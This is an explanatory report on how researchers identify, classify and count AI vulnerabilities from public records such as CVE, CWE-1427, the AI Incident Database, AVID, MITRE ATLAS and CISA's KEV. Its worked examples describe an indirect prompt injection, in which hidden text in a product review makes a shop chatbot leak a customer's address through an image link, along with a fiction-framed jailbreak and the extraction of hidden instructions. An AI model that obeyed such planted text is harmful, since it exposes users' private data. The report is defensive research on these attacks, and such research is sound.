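# Identifying vulnerabilities and threat vectors in AI systems from public data, and peer review of the findings

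## What a vulnerability, a threat vector and an incident are

Identifying vulnerabilities in AI systems from public data is a branch of computer security research. Researchers use published records of flaws, attacks and failures to work out how attackers can harm systems built on machine learning. Other specialists then judge whether each claim is true, correctly classified and still current. The records include lists of software flaws, databases of AI failures, vendors' notices, security companies' reports on attackers, and research papers. Different communities compiled these records for different purposes and use words like "incident" differently, so the terms need to be defined first.

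An invented example can illustrate all three terms. An online shop runs a customer-service chatbot built on a large language model. When a customer asks a question, the software searches a store of help pages and product reviews and adds the closest matches to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The chatbot can also read the logged-in customer's account. An attacker with an account at the shop posts a kettle review that includes a paragraph in white text on a white background. The paragraph instructs any chatbot that processes the page to write the customer's name, address and last order into the web address of an image on the attacker's server. A week later, another customer logs in and asks how to descale the kettle. The software retrieves the review, and the model follows the hidden instructions. Her browser then tries to load the image, and the attacker's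 server logs her details.

### The terms, applied to the chatbot

A weakness is a general type of flaw, in this case the failure to keep instructions apart from data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace this whole family of attacks to generative models taking in instructions and data through one channel.

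A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific system that someone can use to break its security. The standard wording comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the programme that gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a single identifier. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means that secrets get out, data or behaviour becomes wrong, or the service stops working. The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one.

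The shop's chatbot arguably has two vulnerabilities. It gives retrieved text the same standing as the shop's own instructions, and its chat window loads images from any address. Fixing either one would have stopped this leak but left the other in place. Deciding whether to count them separately still takes judgement. The CVE Program tells the organisations that assign its identifiers to give separate ones to flaws that a vendor can fix independently, to treat conditions that depend on each other as one flaw, and to assign a single identifier when in doubt.

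The threat vector is the route by which an attacker reaches and uses the vulnerability. In this example, it is a review that the shop's software files in the document store. A supplier's manual could carry the same hidden paragraph, which would make it another vector to the same vulnerability. Screening reviews would therefore close one route without fixing the vulnerability.

An incident is an event in which harm occurred or nearly occurred. The customer's loss of her data is an incident. If her browser had refused to load the image, the event would have been a near miss, which still counts as an incident. If an employee had found the flaw in testing, before anyone planted a review, there would have been a vulnerability but no incident.

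Of the three terms, "incident" varies most in usage. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), by the database's editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, defines it as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The paper classes harms that have yet to occur as "issues", which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls "hazards". Its definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker, and one of its near-harm incidents concerns Uber's autonomous cars running red lights. *Position* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI security incident more narrowly, as one caused by an attack. A researcher who counts "AI incidents" as evidence about attackers will therefore include many malfunctions that involved no attack.

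A finding is a claim that a vulnerability or threat vector exists, whether or not anyone has checked it. It can come from a researcher, a tool, or a customer whose screenshot is captioned "this chatbot leaks addresses". An advisory is a notice in which a vendor, project or agency describes a vulnerability and its remedy.

### The main kinds of attack

In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the data from which a model learns. Vassilev and colleagues describe three real cases. Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours of contact with users. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to shift its spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service for analysing suspicious files, someone submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family so that the classifier would mislabel it. All three attacks relied on the system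 continuing to learn after release. The kettle review doesn't change the model's learned parameters, and deleting it ends the attack. Vassilev and colleagues class this technique as prompt injection, but researchers also call it "poisoning" a document store, so a keyword search for "poisoning" will return both kinds of attack.

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, not the model itself. Small changes to an image have made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs, and certain glasses have made them mistake the wearer for someone else. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate what to change, while one who can only submit inputs and see the results has to search for it, which is slower.

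Model extraction means stealing information about a model by querying it. The attacker sends many inputs to a commercial service and uses the answers to infer the model's structure or parameters, or to build a copy that performs the same task about as well. Researchers have used this method to recover one layer of commercial language models, along with the models' previously undisclosed internal dimensions. Extraction is often a step toward another attack, since an attacker with a good copy can use it to prepare evasion attacks.

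Prompt injection exploits the way applications combine untrusted text with trusted instructions. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text, perhaps to make the chatbot reveal its confidential instructions. For some combinations of model and dataset, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 per cent of such instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in something the system will read, and the user is often the victim. The chatbot case is an indirect injection. MITRE, the US non-profit that founded CVE, describes a similar real case from 2023, in which text on a malicious website could reach ChatGPT through a plugin, take over a chat session and steal the conversation's history.

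Finally, an attacker may target the ordinary software around a model instead of the model itself. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, describe the ShadowRay case, which involved Ray, a program for spreading AI workloads over many machines. Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not check whether the sender had permission. Security scans missed this because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or a feature. For seven months attackers ran their own jobs on other people's machines, stole sensitive information and mined cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to conventional security taxonomies, so a study using only their categories could not classify one of the costliest cases on record.

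### Where the catalogues came from

CVE began because security tools and databases used different names for the same flaw. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes an attempt at MITRE to combine the output of several security tools. Mann and Christey found one flaw in NFS, a file-sharing system, under three unrelated names in three sources. They also could not tell how many NFS flaws existed. One scanner had 13 tests for them, each citing the same 6 advisories, while a search of one database gave 20 results and a search of another gave 4. Christey later recalled, in Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009), that a tool advertising 400 vulnerabilities covered about as many distinct problems as a tool advertising 200.

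Without common names, someone has to match entries between every pair of databases. Ten databases would need 45 sets of links, but only ten if each one links to a single shared list. Mann and Christey proposed a plain list and left classification for later, much as chemists had a list of 33 elements some eighty years before the periodic table. The list opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. Other catalogues built on it. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores and product names to CVE records, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) supplies standard names for types of flaw.

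The AI Incident Database opened in November 2020 as a shared record of AI failures. McGregor (2020) argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because the field had only lists that individuals kept on Google Docs and GitHub. He took the numbered identifier from CVE and the searchable narrative from aviation safety databases. One number can cover many documents. For example, incident 3, the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, had 18 reports attached at the outset. The launch announcement, the Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, lists product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers as the database's users, but not security analysts, which partly explains what its entries lack.

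A month earlier, Microsoft, MITRE and other partners had released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a chart for security analysts of the methods that attackers use against machine learning. In *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), Microsoft reported that attacks on commercial systems had been increasing for four years and that the systems' owners had often never examined their security. The partners renamed the matrix MITRE ATLAS in 2021, according to teaching material from the University of South Australia. ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of intruders' methods, and adds case studies.

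The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), whose first entries date from 2022, gives identifiers to flaws in models and datasets, including flaws unrelated to security. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reproduces an AVID report on a model that rates the sentiment of the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. This flaw would not normally qualify for a CVE identifier because it has no effect on security.

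OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications in 2023. Developers were then rushing to build on chatbots and had no short, shared checklist of what could go wrong. The list ranks types of risk, with prompt injection first, and does not record individual flaws or events.

### One leak in six kinds of record

Because each catalogue had its own purpose, each would preserve a different part of the kettle affair.

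| Record | What it would contain | What it would probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| CVE record | Product, affected versions, type of flaw, links, fixed version | The planted review, the customer, the harm done |
| Vendor's advisory | The flaw and its remedy, such as an update or a change of settings | The number of victims |
| AI Incident Database entry | Date, the shop as alleged deployer, the harmed party, press reports | Software version, exact technical cause |
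| AVID report | Description of the flaw, references, risk category, stage of development | The victim and the course of events |
| ATLAS case study | The attacker's steps, matched to known techniques | The version to repair, the full extent of harm |
| Research paper | How the attack works and how often it succeeded in trials | Whether anyone used it on this shop |

Some of these records might never exist. The CVE Program advises against assigning identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. That would exclude a chatbot built for the shop's own staff, but it is debatable whether it would exclude a private system that customers can reach. A record is much more likely if the shop bought the chatbot from a vendor, though it would name the vendor's product and not the shop. The AI Incident Database would have an entry only if somebody had reported the leak publicly. The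 proposed reporting standards don't fill the gap between CVE records and incident entries either. Bieringer and colleagues examined the OECD's scheme for describing AI incidents and found that none of its 29 fields covers the attacker or their ability to exploit a flaw.

The opposite problem is having too many documents about one incident. Suppose the leak produces two CVE records, one advisory, six newspaper articles, one AVID report and one ATLAS case study. These eleven documents describe one incident, two vulnerabilities and one threat vector, so counting documents would overstate the number of incidents elevenfold.

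### The order of the work

A study first sets its scope by choosing which systems, kinds of flaw and years to cover. In the shop's case, the team must decide whether a leak through a retrieved document counts as an AI vulnerability. It then chooses sources, each of which will miss some events, and collects their records into a corpus, a fixed and dated set that others can re-examine. Next it classifies the records, placing the kettle review under indirect prompt injection rather than data poisoning. Before counting, it merges the eleven documents into one event.

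The next step is verification, because a record may repeat a claim that nobody has tested. Someone rebuilds the chatbot or obtains the affected version, plants a review and checks whether the data leaks. Qualified people who did not produce the finding then review the evidence, the classification and the stated severity. Finally, the team decides whether to keep or retire the entry, and it has to repeat that decision as systems change. Once the shop has repaired both flaws and nobody is running the old version, the vulnerability no longer exists, but the weakness stays in the catalogue as long as other chatbots take instructions from the documents they retrieve.

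## Deciding which flaws count as AI vulnerabilities

A team compiling AI vulnerabilities has to decide which reports to keep before it can count anything. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several rules for this, and the rules conflict even in ordinary cases. Four invented examples show how they differ.

A developer downloads a trained model from a public site and opens it with an AI library. The file is in pickle, a Python storage format that can hold program instructions as well as data. The library runs those instructions as it loads the file, which gives the uploader control of the developer's machine. The shop's chatbot obeys the paragraph hidden in the kettle review and leaks a customer's details. A user of a public chatbot frames a request as a scene from a novel and gets instructions for picking locks, which the vendor had trained the model to refuse. Security researchers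 call this a jailbreak. No private data leaks, and the user gains no access to anything. An employer's software, which nobody has attacked, ranks job applicants with a model trained on past hiring decisions and places women below equally qualified men.

### Flaws that would not exist without AI

One rule classifies flaws by their origin. For the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), the consultancy Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University compiled tables of vulnerabilities from published literature. They labelled a flaw "AI" if it emerges only because AI, particularly machine learning, is present; "Software" if it lies in the underlying software and would persist without AI; and both if it can arise either way.

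Of the 32 entries in the tables, 11 are labelled "AI", 6 "Software" and 15 both. A team that wants only flaws exclusive to AI would keep 11, and one that also accepts shared flaws would keep 26. This choice matters more than the rule itself, and a team can easily leave it unstated.

The leak from the shop's chatbot counts at least partly as an AI vulnerability, because the tables label the injection of commands into a model "AI". But the chat window also loads images from any address, which is an ordinary web flaw, so a list limited to AI flaws would omit one of the leak's two causes.

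The model file is harder to classify because the answer depends on how one words the flaw. Running instructions from an untrusted file is a problem older than modern machine learning, but if the flaw is worded as "a program runs instructions from a model file", it could not exist without models. In the tables, code flaws and insecure supply chains have the joint label, which seems sensible, though someone who preferred the narrower wording could defend the other answer.

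The rule seems difficult to apply consistently, judging by the study's own classifications. Insufficient logging counts as a software flaw at the design stage but a joint one at the maintenance stage. The study classifies insider threats as "AI", although disloyal employees can sabotage any system, and corrupted training labels as joint, although they occur only in machine learning.

The rule also sorts vulnerabilities without testing whether something is one. The lock-picking instructions pass easily, since only a trained model has refusals that a prompt can bypass. It is unclear whether the hiring tool counts. The tables include "bias injection", which the department describes as deliberately introducing bias, but the same entry lists biased training data as a possible source.

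### The CVE Program's security test

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability by damage to security or the violation of a security policy, so whether the product contains AI is almost irrelevant. The current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, forbid the organisations that assign identifiers (CVE Numbering Authorities) from basing their decisions solely on the type of technology, and list artificial intelligence as an example. A study that adopts this definition still needs a separate way to identify the AI cases.

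The model file passes because the attacker gains access to a machine. But ten programs that load pickle files unsafely can count as one vulnerability or as ten, depending on their code and the file format. If they all share the same vulnerable code, the rules require one identifier. If each has its own code, the rules require ten identifiers when a secure way of using the format exists, and one when it doesn't. CNAs that can't tell should assign separate identifiers.

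The leaking chatbot also passes, assuming its software is publicly available. A similar real case is CVE-2024-3303, published in February 2025, a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, GitLab's term for a work ticket. The record's weakness type is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, from the Common Weakness Enumeration.

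The jailbreak probably does not count as a vulnerability. CNAs should not treat behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability, and obtaining text about locks gives nobody access to a system. They should also not count the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques", which arguably describes a model's trained refusals. However, one could argue that the vendor's content rules are a security policy, or that refusals any patient user can defeat are "fundamentally ineffective", which the rules make an exception for. If a CNA cannot clearly decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier anyway, so that people have a name for the problem.

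Some published records are borderline. CVE-2026-126767 describes a flaw in REMS, an OpsTree product, that let logged-in users prompt its chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. The security company VulnCheck assigned the identifier and rated the flaw 5.3 out of 10. As in the lock-picking case, the assistant produced text it should have withheld, but here the text was the operator's own confidential material.

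The hiring tool's bias does not count as a vulnerability because it involves no breach of security. If an attacker had tampered with the model to produce the same rankings, a CNA could treat the altered product as a vulnerability, although the rules do not require it to.

Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability also depends on who decides. Under the CVE rules, other CNAs should agree when a supplier says that its product has a vulnerability, but there is no matching instruction for when a supplier says it doesn't. In January, the CVE Board (2026), which approves the rules, discussed a case in which a vendor had not regarded a reported problem as a vulnerability and another CNA eventually published the record. Some participants said that these decisions can be ambiguous when the guidance does not clearly cover the situation.

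The ShadowRay campaign shows why it matters which flaws count as vulnerabilities. It targeted Ray, software whose job interface did not check permissions. Under the 2026 rules, CNAs should count default settings that enable direct exploitation, but they may decline to count defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. Both provisions could plausibly apply to Ray, so the revised rules do not fully settle whether that kind of problem is a flaw or a feature.

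### The playbook for AI products

General rules leave much to interpretation, and the CVE Program has been working on specific guidance for AI. Its AI Working Group dates from August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, a commentary by the security company Zafran. By January 2025 the group was drafting a document on when AI-related flaws should receive identifiers (minutes of the CVE Board, 2025). The Board's minutes from that spring mention an "AI Playbook" and a proposal to add AI tags to records. Tags would let researchers select AI records without guessing at keywords. In mid-2025 the Board heard that the group had also compiled a sample of existing AI-related records.

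The working group presented its draft to the CVE Board (2025) on 1 October. The draft was meant for organisations releasing products that contain AI, and it covered problems including prompt injection and bugs in loading model files. The group's main point was that most issues arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. Board members discussed whether to publish the draft as a white paper or a blog post, and whether it distinguished vulnerabilities precisely enough from weaknesses and exploits.

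No playbook appears to have been published as of early December 2026, fourteen months later. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on using AI to find flaws, which produced no clear consensus on how far the programme should change. The August rules list no changes specific to AI. For now a study can apply the general rules to AI products, but it should not cite the playbook as settled policy. The October draft still suggests how the programme would treat the model file and the leaking chatbot, since both flaws lie in software around a model.

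### A wider category of flaw

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source system for reporting problems with AI to several recipients at once. It uses the broader term "flaw" for conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. This is very close to the second half of the CVE definition. The main difference is that the policy does not have to be about security.

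With that change, all four examples count as vulnerabilities. The jailbreak violates the vendor's safety policy. The hiring tool violates a policy against discrimination, which almost every employer has, at least implicitly. It also becomes an incident once it harms an applicant.

Longpre and colleagues chose such breadth because they compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that people who discover a flaw often can't tell which systems will accept it. Four of the 12, including those of Anthropic and Google, accept only vulnerabilities. Google's programme accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack, with content violations going elsewhere. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor accept hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents of every kind. FLARE-AI accepts everything, asks reporters to classify the problem early on, and then shows them questions that depend on their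 answers.

A researcher should be careful about borrowing its vocabulary, though. The designers give "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same definition, a condition that may lead to an incident, and distinguish them only by whether safety engineers or security specialists use the term. That may suit a reporting form, but someone coding records can't use it to tell the two apart.

| Example | UK study's label | CVE rules | FLARE-AI |
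|---|---|---|---|
| Model file that runs code | AI and software | Vulnerability | Flaw |
| Chatbot that leaks data | AI, with a software flaw in the chat window | Vulnerability | Flaw |
| Jailbreak that yields only text | AI | Probably not a vulnerability | Flaw |
| Biased hiring tool, no attacker | Unclear | Not a vulnerability | Flaw |

The definition a study uses can have a large effect on its results. Suppose a team collects 100 reports: 40 of unsafe model loaders, 25 of leaking chatbots, 25 of jailbreaks and 10 of biased hiring tools. If it keeps only flaws exclusive to AI, and leaves out the hiring tools, it has 50 reports, and 50 per cent of them are of leaking chatbots. Under the CVE rules, it keeps the 65 reports of model loaders and leaking chatbots, and the share is 38 per cent. Under FLARE-AI's definition, it keeps all 100, and the share is 25 per cent. Three papers could therefore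 publish three different figures for the prevalence of data-leaking prompt injection from the same reports.

### RAND's breakdown by component

In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (2026), Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, instead divide a generative AI system into its parts and look for ways each can be vulnerable. The parts range from the training data, through tokenisation (splitting text into units a model can process) and the layers of the neural network, to the interfaces through which people use the finished system. They identify 31 classes of vulnerability. Classifying flaws by part helps developers see what to change. Most taxonomies of AI security start from what attackers do, which makes this harder to see because one attack can depend on flaws in several parts.

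The RAND researchers rate vulnerabilities in training data as the greatest overall risk, because poisoned data can leave weaknesses that spread across deployments. They also regard the interfaces as major points of exposure, including the context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and the retrieval software that fetched the kettle review.

RAND describes many of the vulnerabilities as only partly patchable. A programmer can usually fix an ordinary bug by replacing the faulty lines of code. Many of RAND's classes of vulnerability come instead from the data, the model's design or the objective it learned to optimise, so there may be no faulty lines to replace. The shop could filter out white text on a white background, but the next attacker could put the same instruction in visible text. Retraining the model to ignore such instructions might make these attacks succeed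 less often without ruling them out. RAND therefore advises limiting what the system can do, verifying where its data came from and monitoring its behaviour. For the chatbot, that could mean blocking images from outside addresses.

As this report uses the terms, RAND's 31 classes are weaknesses, not vulnerabilities. A team could use them to label the component at fault in a record, but not to decide whether the record belongs in the study. The framework is for generative AI, so it may not cover a hiring tool that only scores applicants. Alhajjar and colleagues themselves call for clear criteria for classifying AI-specific weaknesses and fitting them into existing systems for managing vulnerabilities.

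### CWE-1427, a weakness type written for AI

One such weakness, prompt injection, already has an entry in a standard list, the Common Weakness Enumeration. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the language model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. Two contributors submitted material on prompt injection in 2023. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and the list's AI working group then revised it. The list classifies prompt injection as a kind of command injection, under the general entry CWE-77.

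The entry is narrower than its popular name suggests. Under its mapping guidance, analysts should check that the fault lies in how the product constructs the prompt. Jailbreaks may need a different type, and so may prompts built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, as may happen in indirect prompt injection. The kettle review is one such case. Yet the description also lists retrieval-augmented generation as a way for malicious text to enter, so competent analysts could disagree about whether the shop's chatbot belongs under this entry.

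By early December 2026, 32 CVE records cited CWE-1427. At least one appears to be mislabeled. CVE-2026-124158 describes a flaw in IBM i, an operating system for business computers, that could let a user gain administrator privileges because the system called a library without specifying where to find it. The description doesn't mention a language model. The intended type was probably CWE-427, which covers uncontrolled search paths and differs by one digit. A count of prompt injections based on CWE-1427 would include this operating-system flaw and miss any injections that CNAs had filed under other types.

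A better example is CVE-2026-136267, a November 2026 record for a flaw in Kiro Web, an Amazon service in which AI agents write software. If an agent repeated crafted content back to the user, an outsider could run commands in a subscriber's development environment. Amazon gave the record two types, CWE-1427 and the long-established entry for operating-system command injection. According to the description, the flaw worked in combination with specific models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. But the field for affected products lists only Kiro Web, so searching that field for the models' names would miss the record. The record also has no AI tag.

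### Existing systems or separate ones

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for fitting AI into the existing CVE system by keeping most model behaviour out of it. NVIDIA compares a model to a database. If a badly written website passes an attacker's malicious query to its database, the database answers as designed and the website is at fault. Likewise, a model that responds to a hostile prompt is performing inference normally, so any identifier should go to the application that failed to control access or detect the prompt. NVIDIA treats unsafe loading of a model file as a flaw in the loading software, and bias and the memorising of training data as statistical properties that application designers have to manage. It makes one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned, because the poisoned file is a distinct object that users can identify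 and remove.

Bieringer and colleagues believe that adapting the existing processes is "doomed to fail". They accept that CVE can handle bugs in AI frameworks, such as one in TensorFlow. Their objection concerns attacks on models and data. Owners usually keep both confidential, which makes it hard to share or reproduce a vulnerability, and it may be unclear who should fix it. An evasion attack may also work on any model that accepts inputs, whereas a CVE record describes a flaw in a particular product. They propose an independent body to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents.

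Although their titles suggest more disagreement, both sides think that many attacks exploit properties common to whole classes of models. NVIDIA concludes that an identifier for each affected model would add noise, while Bieringer and colleagues conclude that AI needs other arrangements. On this point NVIDIA seems right about CVE, but its argument doesn't show that the common property should go unrecorded. Lists of weaknesses exist to record such properties, and CWE-1427 shows that an existing list can add an AI-specific type. According to Cisco, which helps lead the CWE working group on AI, the list has also gained AI-related examples under older types such as SQL injection and path traversal.

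Confidentiality is a more serious difficulty, but it isn't unique to AI. The CVE rules provide a tag for flaws in products that exist only as hosted services. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the code of these services, so readers of such a record depend heavily on the vendor's account. CNAs should assign an identifier whether or not a fix is available, so a flaw that can be only partly patched still qualifies. They may assign another if an incomplete fix leaves a system insecure.

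The database comparison is weaker than NVIDIA suggests. A careful programmer can separate a database command from the data in it with long-established methods. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from data, which is why RAND treats some of these weaknesses as structural. The Kiro Web flaw also depended on the choice of model. An application's developer may be the right person to act, but may need to know which models make an attack possible. NVIDIA also has an interest in the rule it proposes, because it publishes models and the rule would place most of the responsibility on application developers.

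Opinion is even more divided on whether jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, calls them the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability and argues that they need a standard measure of severity because nobody will ever fully solve the problem. A score for how much harmful assistance a jailbreak yields would help vendors decide what to fix, even if jailbreaks never receive CVE identifiers and their output isn't considered a security breach.

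The case for going beyond CVE is strongest for the hiring tool. A security catalogue would reject the tool's bias as an entry, and NVIDIA's advice to deal with bias in application design would leave no public record of the failure. As a middle course, AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* proposes reusing the CVE process with the fewest changes needed to admit machine-learning flaws outside the classic definition. It acknowledges that the process is mostly untested.

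New reporting systems can also create more work for researchers. Longpre and colleagues heard from researchers who found flaws affecting several developers and had to file a separate report with each. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Another independent system would add another form, so FLARE-AI's designers chose to connect the existing channels instead of replacing them. Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth, who signed the paper calling adaptation doomed, also co-wrote FLARE-AI. The positions are compatible if AI flaws need new kinds of information but the reports can still go through existing institutions.

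The dispute matters less for a study of public records if the team labels security impact and the role of AI separately. Maugeri (2025) did something similar in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorting records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those involving adversarial attacks on AI. A team can collect records broadly, apply both labels and then report the total under whichever rule a reader prefers.

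## Choosing public sources and knowing their gaps

Once a team has settled on a definition, it needs records to apply it to. A public record exists only if somebody noticed a problem, had a reason to report it and met the source's rules for accepting reports. Each source therefore consistently misses certain threats, and collecting more records from it won't reveal them.

### Incident databases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether it describes an incident. Each entry gives a title, a short description, the date, the system involved, the alleged deployer and the harmed party. In March 2026 the database held 1,366 incidents supported by 5,499 reports, according to a tracker that Krawczyk and colleagues cite. By 2024, 96 named contributors had submitted more than 3,300 reports, an average of over 30 each, so the interests of a fairly small group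 influence what the database contains.

Entries can also have optional labels for the type of harm or the technical cause. When the database had just over 750 incidents, annotators had applied one of the two main labelling schemes to 214 of them and the other to 188. A researcher who filters by either scheme would search only about a quarter of the database.

The editors' hardest decision is often what to treat as one incident. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty component came into use, and the harm continued long afterwards because many of the children went into foster care. The editors could have treated each family's experience as a separate incident, but the database has one entry for the whole scandal.

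How the editors record a disinformation campaign depends partly on press coverage. If a single event, such as a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, gets enough reporting, they can give it its own number. Otherwise they record the campaign as a whole. Some Tesla crashes have their own entries, while another entry covers a US investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. The editors have proposed calling a repeated failure a "variant" if it has the same causes and systems as a known incident and similar harms. They also accept harms to society at large, such as YouTube allegedly recommending election-fraud videos to the viewers most sceptical of the result, even when it is unclear whether any individual was harmed.

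These choices are reasonable for a public archive, but they mean the number of incidents isn't a count of attacks or victims. If the hidden paragraph in the kettle review had exposed 500 customers, the database might still have only one entry.

The editors work from news reports, legal allegations and other public statements, which often omit the model involved or the number of people affected. The operator may not know these details either if its logs were incomplete or destroyed. Sometimes no one can establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

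The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, an optional scheme, marks this uncertainty explicitly, though the database's core editing method doesn't. Annotators label each technical cause as known or potential, quote the passage that supports it, and explain their reasoning so that later reviewers can revise the label. A security study should keep known and potential causes separate and not count a potential prompt injection as a confirmed one. The taxonomy works less well for incidents in which attackers use a system as designed, for example to make a deepfake, because there is no technical failure to explain.

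Two other collections index similar public reports. Editors compile the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository by hand, while the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor relies heavily on software that gathers news articles. All three depend on publicity, so an attack the victim kept quiet will probably be missing from all of them. Finding an event in all three doesn't independently confirm it, since the entries may go back to the same newspaper article.

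### Catalogues made for AI

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) covers flaws that the general databases would reject, but it is very small. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its public site in March 2026. The vulnerabilities all dated from 2022 (13) or 2023 (27), while five of the reports dated from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. AVID can provide examples, but it has only 50 entries, so adding one can change a percentage by about two points. It has no entries about AI agents, most of which appeared after 2023, so it cannot be used to judge how safe they are.

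Krawczyk and colleagues describe AVID as covering only the development of AI systems, not their deployment. But the AVID report they reproduce, about the film-sentiment model, is labeled "Deployment". A team should therefore check AVID's entries before excluding it for not covering deployment.

MITRE ATLAS is more useful for studying how attacks proceed than for estimating how common they are. MITRE and outside contributors write its case studies, some of which describe researchers' exercises rather than criminal attacks. Contributors choose cases because they are instructive, so a technique that appears in ten case studies isn't necessarily twice as common as one that appears in five.

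Figures derived from ATLAS also need checking. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one study that found 89 real-world attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database combined. They also cite an analysis of 500 attacks from a dataset with ATLAS in its name, in which 53.6 per cent targeted models. The two counts seem unlikely to describe the same body of real attacks. Anyone using the percentage should first find out where the 500 records came from.

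### General vulnerability databases

CVE records come from a much larger group of contributors. A person who finds a flaw usually reports it to the product's vendor or another CNA, which writes or edits the description. More than 400 CNAs handle particular products (Gamblin, 2026, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*). On 1 May, a system that estimates the chance of exploitation had scores for 329,934 CVE records. Adding the monthly totals from *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives roughly 416,000 by the end of November.

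Some CVE identifiers don't lead to a usable record. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can reserve an identifier before releasing any details, reject it later, or mark it as disputed if the vendor challenges the flaw. Some published records have turned out to be fabricated, so publication doesn't prove that a flaw is real. The CVE list also misses most flaws in systems that companies build for themselves.

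GitHub Security Advisories cover open-source packages, which include most of the libraries that AI developers install. Project maintainers write many of the advisories, and GitHub's staff review them. Each one lists the package, the affected versions and usually the fixed version. OSV, a database run by Google, combines advisories from GitHub and other sources in a format that lets software search by exact package version. The entries for a flaw in OSV, GitHub and CVE often come from a single report.

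The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), which lists only CVE records for flaws that CISA has evidence attackers have used. KEV had 1,587 entries on 1 May 2026, or about one for every 200 CVE records. It can't include attacks on flaws without a CVE identifier. This excludes many attacks on privately built AI systems, so KEV is of limited use for judging whether an AI threat is still relevant.

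Counts of KEV entries can also measure different things. The monthly figure in SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) covers flaws published that month that are now in KEV. The security company warns that this isn't the number CISA added that month. If CISA adds a flaw from 2023 to the catalogue today, the first measure counts it under 2023 and the second under 2026.

### Why CVE totals for 2026 differ

Published totals of vulnerability records for 2026 range from under 58,000 to over 100,000, mainly because they come from different dates in a year of very fast growth. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities and their exploitation, showed 57,883 records for the first eight months. Epoch AI's table has another 14,922 for September and 17,001 for October, bringing the total to 89,806. At November's average of 574 a day, about 7,500 more would have appeared by 13 November, for a total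 of roughly 97,300.

This is close to one of the two mid-November counts in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 records on the morning of 14 November, while VulnCheck had already counted 100,222 the previous afternoon. The gap of about 2,600 must come from differences in how the two count. By the end of November, Epoch AI's total was 106,057, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025.

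The choice of source can also change the apparent trend. Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Epoch AI counted 4,275 and 12,252 for the same months. The monthly rate doubled in Google's data and nearly tripled in Epoch AI's. A study should name its source and the date of its data, and should use the same source for all the months it compares.

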